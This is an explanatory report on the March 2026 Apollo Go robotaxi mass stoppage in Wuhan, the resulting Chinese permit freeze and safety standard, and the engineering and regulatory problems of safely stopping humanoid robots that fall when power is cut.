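At about 9 pm on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began telling the police that Apollo Go taxis had stopped in the middle of the road. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites a traffic police officer who said that at least 100 cars stopped. Some passengers were inside for nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries.

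One passenger's car drove a little jerkily from the start, then turned a corner and stopped. According to a message on the screen, the passenger should stay inside with the seat belt fastened, and staff would arrive within about five minutes. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, spoke to customer service, opened the door and left.

Leaving was harder on the ring roads, which are elevated and have no traffic lights. The doors worked, but getting out was dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* describes passengers who were afraid to get out because their cars had stopped in a middle lane with traffic passing on both sides.

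Later accounts describe worse problems. The Chinese article *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports several rear-end collisions and says that the SOS buttons and screen phones could not provide effective help. The Korean article *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026) also mentions rear-end collisions, and emergency calls that did not work properly in some cars. The two articles may share sources. They are compatible with the first passenger's experience, since a button can connect a caller to customer service without bringing anyone to the car.

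### What is known about the cause

The police gave a preliminary finding of "system failure", which could describe almost any technical problem, and said that the investigation was continuing. The customer service agent who spoke to the passenger blamed a network fault, but an agent answering calls during an outage may not know the cause.

According to FintecDaily, an unnamed industry insider told the Chinese outlet The Paper that the cars had probably met an unexpected situation and triggered a safety self-check. 凤凰网科技 reported, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk strategy and stopped them where they were.

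The fact that so many cars stopped together is good evidence of a common-cause failure, because independent sensor faults could not explain the timing. Lost contact with the cloud could have stopped them all at once, but so could a faulty software update or an expired security certificate.

The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported in July that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause. FintecDaily found in September that Baidu had still not described the cause or its corrections. Apollo Go did add a risk notice to its terms of service in August. It describes the technology as still in testing and lists network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures among the known risks.

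In November 2026 Baidu's founder, Robin Li, said Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Even if that is true of crashes, a crash rate would not count a taxi that stranded its passengers on an elevated road without hitting anything.

### The permit freeze and the partial restart

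Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan the next day. In April, regulators stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles across China, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. The freeze prevented companies from adding cars, starting new tests or expanding to new cities, but Baidu's rivals continued their existing services. Three government agencies also told cities with robotaxis to review their own operations and improve monitoring.

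The review ended in late June, and some cities gradually resumed issuing permits. In early July, Wuhan residents started posting videos of Apollo Go cars, some carrying safety drivers. By August, passengers could order rides in some outer districts, although users in one district waited a long time without getting a car. These districts have simpler roads and less traffic than the centre, so the restart tested the service where another mass stop would do less harm, but it did not show that the cars could now handle the same failure on a ring road.

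### Waymo's stoppage in San Francisco

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 had also stopped many taxis run by Waymo, Google's sister company. According to FintecDaily, the cut disabled traffic lights and triggered a minimal-risk response in which the cars stopped where they were.

In San Francisco, the shared cause was a power outage in the city, which everyone could see. In Wuhan, if the police were right, the cause was in the taxi system itself. The two events had similar effects on the streets because each fleet's cars ran identical software, so every car that met the trigger responded the same way.

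### Why a hundred stopped cars are a different problem

A single stopped car is a manageable hazard because help can reach it quickly. Suppose an operator has ten recovery crews, and each takes 15 minutes to reach and remove a car. One stranded car blocks a lane for 15 minutes. If 100 cars stop at once, the last one waits two and a half hours. Together the cars block lanes for about 138 hours, 550 times as long as the single car. The real figure would be higher because the crews would have to drive through the traffic jams the cars caused.

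Remote assistance has the same weakness. If 100 cars requested help at once and each request took two minutes, a team with one assistant for every three cars could answer them all in about six minutes. With one assistant for every 20 cars, it would take 40 minutes. Adding assistants does not help if the cars have lost their connection.

Emergency planning for robotaxis therefore has to cover the largest number of cars that one event could stop. Shanghai's new testing rules address part of this, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that its author developed with language models and describes as not authoritative. The rules, which took effect on 30 October 2026, require operators to dispatch staff to an immobilised driverless test vehicle within 15 minutes. They also normally require one remote safety officer per vehicle, though with approval one officer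 may cover up to three. These ratios would keep the queue for remote help short, but an operator with ten crews would find the 15-minute limit harder to meet if a hundred cars were stranded than if ten were.

### China's mandatory standard

China issued its first mandatory safety standard for highly automated vehicles, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a recommended standard from 2024. The new standard applies to passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, and Level 4, where the vehicle needs no driver within its permitted area. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver.

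China's mandatory safety standard for autonomous driving systems specifies when a car must begin its minimal-risk strategy and how the car must carry it out, according to the industry ministry's announcement, reprinted in 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). Inspectors will review the manufacturer's safety processes and documents, and an independent laboratory will run tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* lists a Baidu subsidiary among the organisations that drafted the standard.

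The clause most relevant to Wuhan concerns remote assistance. According to 凤凰网科技, the draft submitted for approval in June required a car to carry out a reasonable control strategy with its own systems when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. The ministry's announcement does not mention this clause, but TechNode reports that the published final text covers remote assistance, so some version of the requirement probably remains.

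The clause's effect depends largely on what "reasonable" means. If the cars in Wuhan did stop because they had lost contact with the cloud, they were already responding with their own systems, so a manufacturer could argue that stopping in a middle lane satisfied the clause. To prevent a repeat of the Wuhan stoppages, the standard or its tests would have to require a car to leave a fast road without outside help whenever it still can.

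A draft revision of China's road traffic law would strengthen the incentive to do this. It would hold manufacturers or importers responsible for traffic violations that occur while automated driving is on, and let authorities suspend systems that pose a safety risk. The draft had its first reading in August 2026 and is not yet law.

### Stopping by default or driving on

The main argument for stopping by default is that it depends on few working systems. A car with a failed camera, a crashed planner or an undiagnosed fault can usually still brake, and engineers can test braking far more thoroughly than driving. Continuing relies on a correct diagnosis, and the Cruise taxi shows how harmful a confident wrong one can be. If 1 per cent of the software's diagnoses that only the data link has failed are wrong, then on average one in every 100 cars that drive on after such a diagnosis will have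 a more serious fault.

The argument for driving on is strongest on roads where a stopped car is in danger. Suppose a taxi on an elevated road loses its link to the cloud 1.5 km before an exit, while its sensors, brakes and steering still work. At 30 km/h it would reach the exit in three minutes, and the passengers could get out on an ordinary street instead of waiting in a middle lane. Until then, a driver coming up behind at 60 km/h would close on the taxi at 30 km/h, half as fast as on a stationary car, and a collision would release about a quarter as much energy.

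The choice also depends on whether a fault affects one car or many. Collisions usually happen to one car at a time, so a rule that keeps a car still after any impact blocks one lane for a few minutes and leaves plenty of remote assistants free to check for injured people. A lost network connection can affect every car in the city, so the cars need a response that clears the road without depending on the network.

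After an impact, or after losing track of a person close by, the car should therefore stay where it is until someone has checked around and underneath it. If it has only lost its connection, it should stop accepting passengers, slow down and leave the traffic lane at the first suitable place. A car that can no longer perceive the road can do little except brake in its lane and switch on its hazard lights. Stopping there may be dangerous on a fast road, but it is usually safer than continuing to drive without seeing the road.

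Letting cars keep driving after they lose their connection also makes it harder for an attacker to stop a whole fleet by blocking it. But remote staff can't notice or correct a disconnected car's mistakes, so the journey without a connection should be short.

Operators could limit that journey using the recoverable set described earlier for drones. A taxi would enter an elevated road only if it could reach the next exit or refuge with its own sensors, map and computers. A regulator could test this on a closed track by cutting the connection at random moments and recording where the car stops. Disconnecting a group of cars at once would show whether they all try to stop in the same place.

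## Humanoid robots that fall when power is cut

A two-legged robot needs working motors even to stand still, whereas a car that has braked to a halt stays where it is without further control. Cutting the power, the standard emergency measure for industrial machines, can therefore make the robot fall on someone.

### The emergency stop in ordinary machines

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The first two columns of the table follow Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, and the third gives the effect on a standing humanoid.

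| Category | What the machine does | Effect on a standing humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | The joints go limp and the robot falls |
| 1 | Stops under control, then cuts power | Safe only if the robot is sitting, kneeling or supported by then |
| 2 | Stops under control and keeps power on | The robot stands for as long as its balance controller works |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts, and Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function* (2013) notes that it must take priority over category 1. However, according to Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a motor without power coasts to a stop only if no external force works against it. Engineers rarely need to think about this condition, but a standing humanoid does not meet it because gravity acts on its motors.

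Engineers keep stop circuits separate from ordinary control software because that software may have caused the emergency. In a typical circuit, the stop button signals a safety PLC, a dedicated industrial computer that checks itself for faults. The PLC then opens two contactors, heavy-duty switches that cut the motors' power. If one sticks closed, the other still breaks the circuit.

ISO 13849-1 grades such safety functions by performance level, from a (lowest) to e. The level depends on how much of the circuit is duplicated, how long its parts last before a dangerous failure, what share of those failures it detects and how well it resists common-cause failures. These factors determine the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which must be below one in a million for level d and one in ten million for level e. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* cites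 a Siemens reference design in which the button and the safety PLC together reach about 6 in a billion, or one dangerous failure in roughly 19,000 years of continuous use.

A safety function can have a high performance level and still be unsuitable for the machine, because the level describes only how reliably the function works. For example, a level e circuit designed to cut a humanoid's power would do so very reliably, but the robot would fall.

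### How quickly a humanoid falls

Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026) gives a weight of 128.8 kg for Agility Robotics' new Digit 5.

Consider an illustrative robot that weighs 90 kg and is 1.8 m tall, with its centre of mass at a height *h* of 0.9 m. If its legs fold without resistance, the centre of mass reaches the ground after

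*t* = √(2*h*/*g*) = 0.43 s.

If the legs stay stiff, the robot topples as a rigid body, pivoting at its feet. Its angle from the vertical, *θ*, grows slowly at first and then faster, according to *θ*″ = (*g*/*h*) sin *θ*.

| Type of fall | Time to reach the ground |
|---|---|
| Legs fold without resistance | 0.43 s |
| Stiff legs, walking at 1 m/s when the fault occurs | 0.69 s |
| Stiff legs, standing with a 10-degree lean | 0.89 s |
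| Stiff legs, standing with a 5-degree lean | 1.10 s |

The last three fall times are for a robot modelled as a single mass on a weightless leg. If the mass were spread evenly along the body, a fall from a standing lean would take about 15 per cent longer. In every case the fall releases about 800 joules, equal to the robot's kinetic energy at 4.2 m/s. A stiff robot can hit anyone within 1.8 m, and its head hits the ground at about twice the speed of its middle.

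A controlled crouch would reduce the harm, but lowering the centre of mass by 0.45 m takes 0.6 s if the robot speeds up at 5 m/s² for the first half and slows down at the same rate for the second. That leaves 0.29 s to detect the fault and begin crouching if the robot starts to topple from a 10-degree lean, and 0.09 s if it was walking. The robot would hit the floor before the two-second sensor timeout in the first section expired.

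These figures are optimistic, because a toppling robot has to control its lean as well as its height. If the crouch succeeds, any later fall releases only about half the energy. After a total loss of power, the motors need a reserve battery to perform the crouch.

### Whether the robot can still stop

A walking robot may be unable to stop upright immediately even with full power. Engineers estimate this with the capture point, the spot where the robot would have to place its foot to come to rest. It lies ahead of the centre of mass by

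*v*√(*h*/*g*).

At 0.3 m/s the distance is 9 cm, which may still be under the robot's foot. At 1 m/s it is 30 cm, so the robot has to take at least one more step after someone presses the button.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) define a "safe-stoppable envelope", similar to the recoverable set in the drone designs. For each state, they estimate the probability that a backup controller can bring the robot to a stable stand within a time limit without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint moving past its limit. If the estimate drops below a threshold, the monitor triggers the stop itself.

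The researchers trained the monitor in simulation by starting the backup controller at many points in a task and recording whether the robot stopped safely. Most of these points were easy, so they focused later simulations on the kinds of states where the monitor had made its largest errors. They then ran it on a real Unitree G1. The monitor applies only to a known task and environment, so a factory that gave the robot a new job would need to retrain the monitor.

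*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) adds a controlled fall, which the robot switches to when its estimators predict that an upright stop is no longer likely to work, for example during a fast run. In simulations of a G1, the stop policy succeeded from 96.4 per cent of 179,650 starting states unlike those in its training. The estimators misclassified 3.89 per cent of the unstoppable states as stoppable, and 99.78 per cent of their "stoppable" classifications were correct.

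If all these figures describe the same starting states, the estimators also rejected about a third of the states from which the robot could have stopped, so it would have fallen many times when it didn't need to. The remaining 3.6 per cent of failed stops is also far higher than is normally acceptable in machine safety, although a failure rate per stop in difficult simulated conditions can't be compared directly with a performance level, which is a rate per hour.

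### A certified stop command with an uncertified response

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* shows where the usual methods fail. In the paper, Siemens researchers had a G1 carry a small cube between two stations in a 3 m by 1.5 m workspace. A conveyor enclosed most of the space, and a light curtain (a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it) covered the open side. If someone broke a beam or pressed the emergency button, a safety PLC sent a stop command by radio, and the robot was supposed to stand still until a person reset the system.

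Engineers can calculate a performance level for the stop function only up to the point where the command leaves the PLC. After that, the stop depends on the G1's walking software, whose rate of dangerous failure is unknown and which runs on a computer without a safety rating. Attackers could also take over the G1's main computer.

The researchers tentatively compare the robot's response to a category 1 stop. But while the robot stands under power, its response better fits the definition of category 2. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1. To complete a category 1 stop safely, a humanoid would have to sit down, kneel or lean on a support before its power went off.

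### Controlled collapse, kneeling and wheels

Neura Robotics, a German company, designed its 80 kg humanoid 4NE1 to collapse in a controlled way. Its founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot will try to recover its balance and, if it can't, will fold onto itself like an imploding building. The article gives no test results to support this claim. Based on the fall calculation, the idea seems reasonable, because a folding robot lands close to its feet instead of up to 1.8 m away. However, it can reach the ground in half the time, so anyone right beside it has less chance to move.

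Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of Digit that fell if it lost communication with its external safety controller. The company then put a safety PLC on the robot and added a category 1 stop. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling over.

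According to a March 2025 statement on Business Wire, the safety functions of the PLC in Agility's Digit robot have a performance level d rating. That rating alone does not show how often the robot stays upright during a stop. Agility kept its deployed robots behind physical barriers.

Digit 5, which Agility unveiled on 15 September 2026, is meant to work without them. It stands still or steps back when a person approaches, and squats if the person comes very close. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, describes this as a move away from switching the robot off and on again.

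Kneeling early is a sensible precaution because a robot that develops a fault while kneeling has less far to fall. But the robot has to detect the person in time. Suppose it needs 0.3 s to detect someone and 1 s to kneel. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed that safety engineers usually assume, covers 2.1 m in those 1.3 s. To finish kneeling before the person is within 1.8 m, the robot has to start reacting when they are at least 3.9 m away. It could not do this for someone who steps around a corner 2 m from it.

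Public evidence for Digit 5 is limited. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, bases its description of the kneeling on a promotional video. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, but earlier models had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence about working next to people. Agility plans to give some customers early access in the first half of 2027.

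Other companies avoid the problem by putting the robot on wheels. Dexmate, a Californian firm, places the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Wall Street Journal that the robot "will not fall". This is nearly true for a robot with a wide, heavy base, which can safely cut power to its arms and wheels on level ground. It can still tip if it brakes too hard. A robot whose centre of mass is 0.5 m high and 0.3 m behind the front edge of its base tips at a deceleration of about 5.9 m/s². Lifting a heavy box might raise the centre of mass to 1 m, which would halve that limit.

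### Safety processors and sensors in the workspace

Digit 5 uses Nvidia's IGX Thor computer, part of a safety system called Halos, to help detect people. Amit Goel of Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal that a humanoid's safety and working "brains" need to communicate often and share more context. That would let the robot slow down or step aside where a simple circuit could only stop it. But sharing more hardware and software makes a common-cause failure more likely. According to Nvidia, the inspection company TÜV Rheinland is examining IGX Thor for "certification readiness", which comes before certification.

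Sensors in the building can detect a person whom the robot's cameras can't see, such as someone around a corner. Fort Robotics makes controllers that combine information from several such sources. The building's sensors keep working if the robot's cameras fail, but their warnings have to reach the robot, usually by radio.

The robot therefore needs its own safe response when the link fails. In the Siemens workspace, each radio message carries a sequence number and a checksum, and a watchdog timer makes the robot stand still if valid messages stop arriving. Standing still is much better than falling, but it requires a working balance controller.

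### The malfunction in Beijing

A humanoid robot malfunctioned at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* reports that its remote link "reportedly" failed during a demonstration, and that the robot then fell onto its back and thrashed its arms and legs. Engineers tried to hold it down and appeared to have trouble switching it off.

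Video confirms the thrashing and the attempts to intervene, but the loss of the remote-control link is less certain. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* repeats that explanation alongside a social media post, and Adnkronos' *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti* states it without naming a source. The Russian agency RIA Novosti, citing the Chinese news site Cnwest, describes the fall and the staff's failed attempts to calm the robot but doesn't mention a remote control. None of these reports names the manufacturer, gives a technical finding or mentions an injury. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, lists only damage to property and reputation.

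Cutting power is the right response when a robot is lying on its back, whatever the fault, because it can't fall any further. A humanoid's emergency stop therefore has to account for posture, keeping the power on while the robot stands and cutting it once the robot is down. People nearby also need a way to cut the power without relying on the remote control or reaching between moving limbs.

### Standards for robots that balance

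No published safety standard deals specifically with industrial robots that balance. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025, but the Siemens researchers point out that it assumes a robot becomes safe when it stops or loses power. BSI, the British standards body, says that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing machines.

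ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. The Wall Street Journal reports that the panel expects to publish the standard by mid-2028. In September 2026 a committee was still reviewing the draft, which ISO's member countries would then vote on. The German standards body DIN lists it as a planned European standard too.

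The draft covers robots that could become unstable without power, whether they have legs or balance on wheels. According to ISO, it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose operator has sole control of their speed and direction. A household robot would be excluded for the first reason, and a remote-controlled humanoid at a public exhibition for both.

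### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, will apply before that standard is published. It replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027 and is binding law, whereas ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

Two of its sections apply to rogue subsystems. Section 1.2.1 requires that control systems withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and that a failed wireless connection not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that fell whenever it lost contact with its safety controller, as the earlier Digit did, would be hard to reconcile with the wireless requirement. Section 1.1.9, on "protection against corruption", requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate changes, and to ensure that connecting another device does not create a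 hazard.

In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), industry groups asked for more time. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, they wanted to postpone the cybersecurity provisions to 11 December 2027 because a technical standard on protection against corruption was running late. An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 left the Regulation's general start date unchanged, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary of the amendment, mentions no separate delay for cybersecurity.

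Under the amendment, the detailed requirements for AI that performs a safety function, such as a vision system that detects people, will come under the Machinery Regulation instead of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to adopt them, and the Regulation's general safety requirements apply in the meantime. From January 2027 until about mid-2028, a company that sells a balancing robot in Europe will therefore have to show that the robot meets these general requirements without a dedicated standard for how it should stop.
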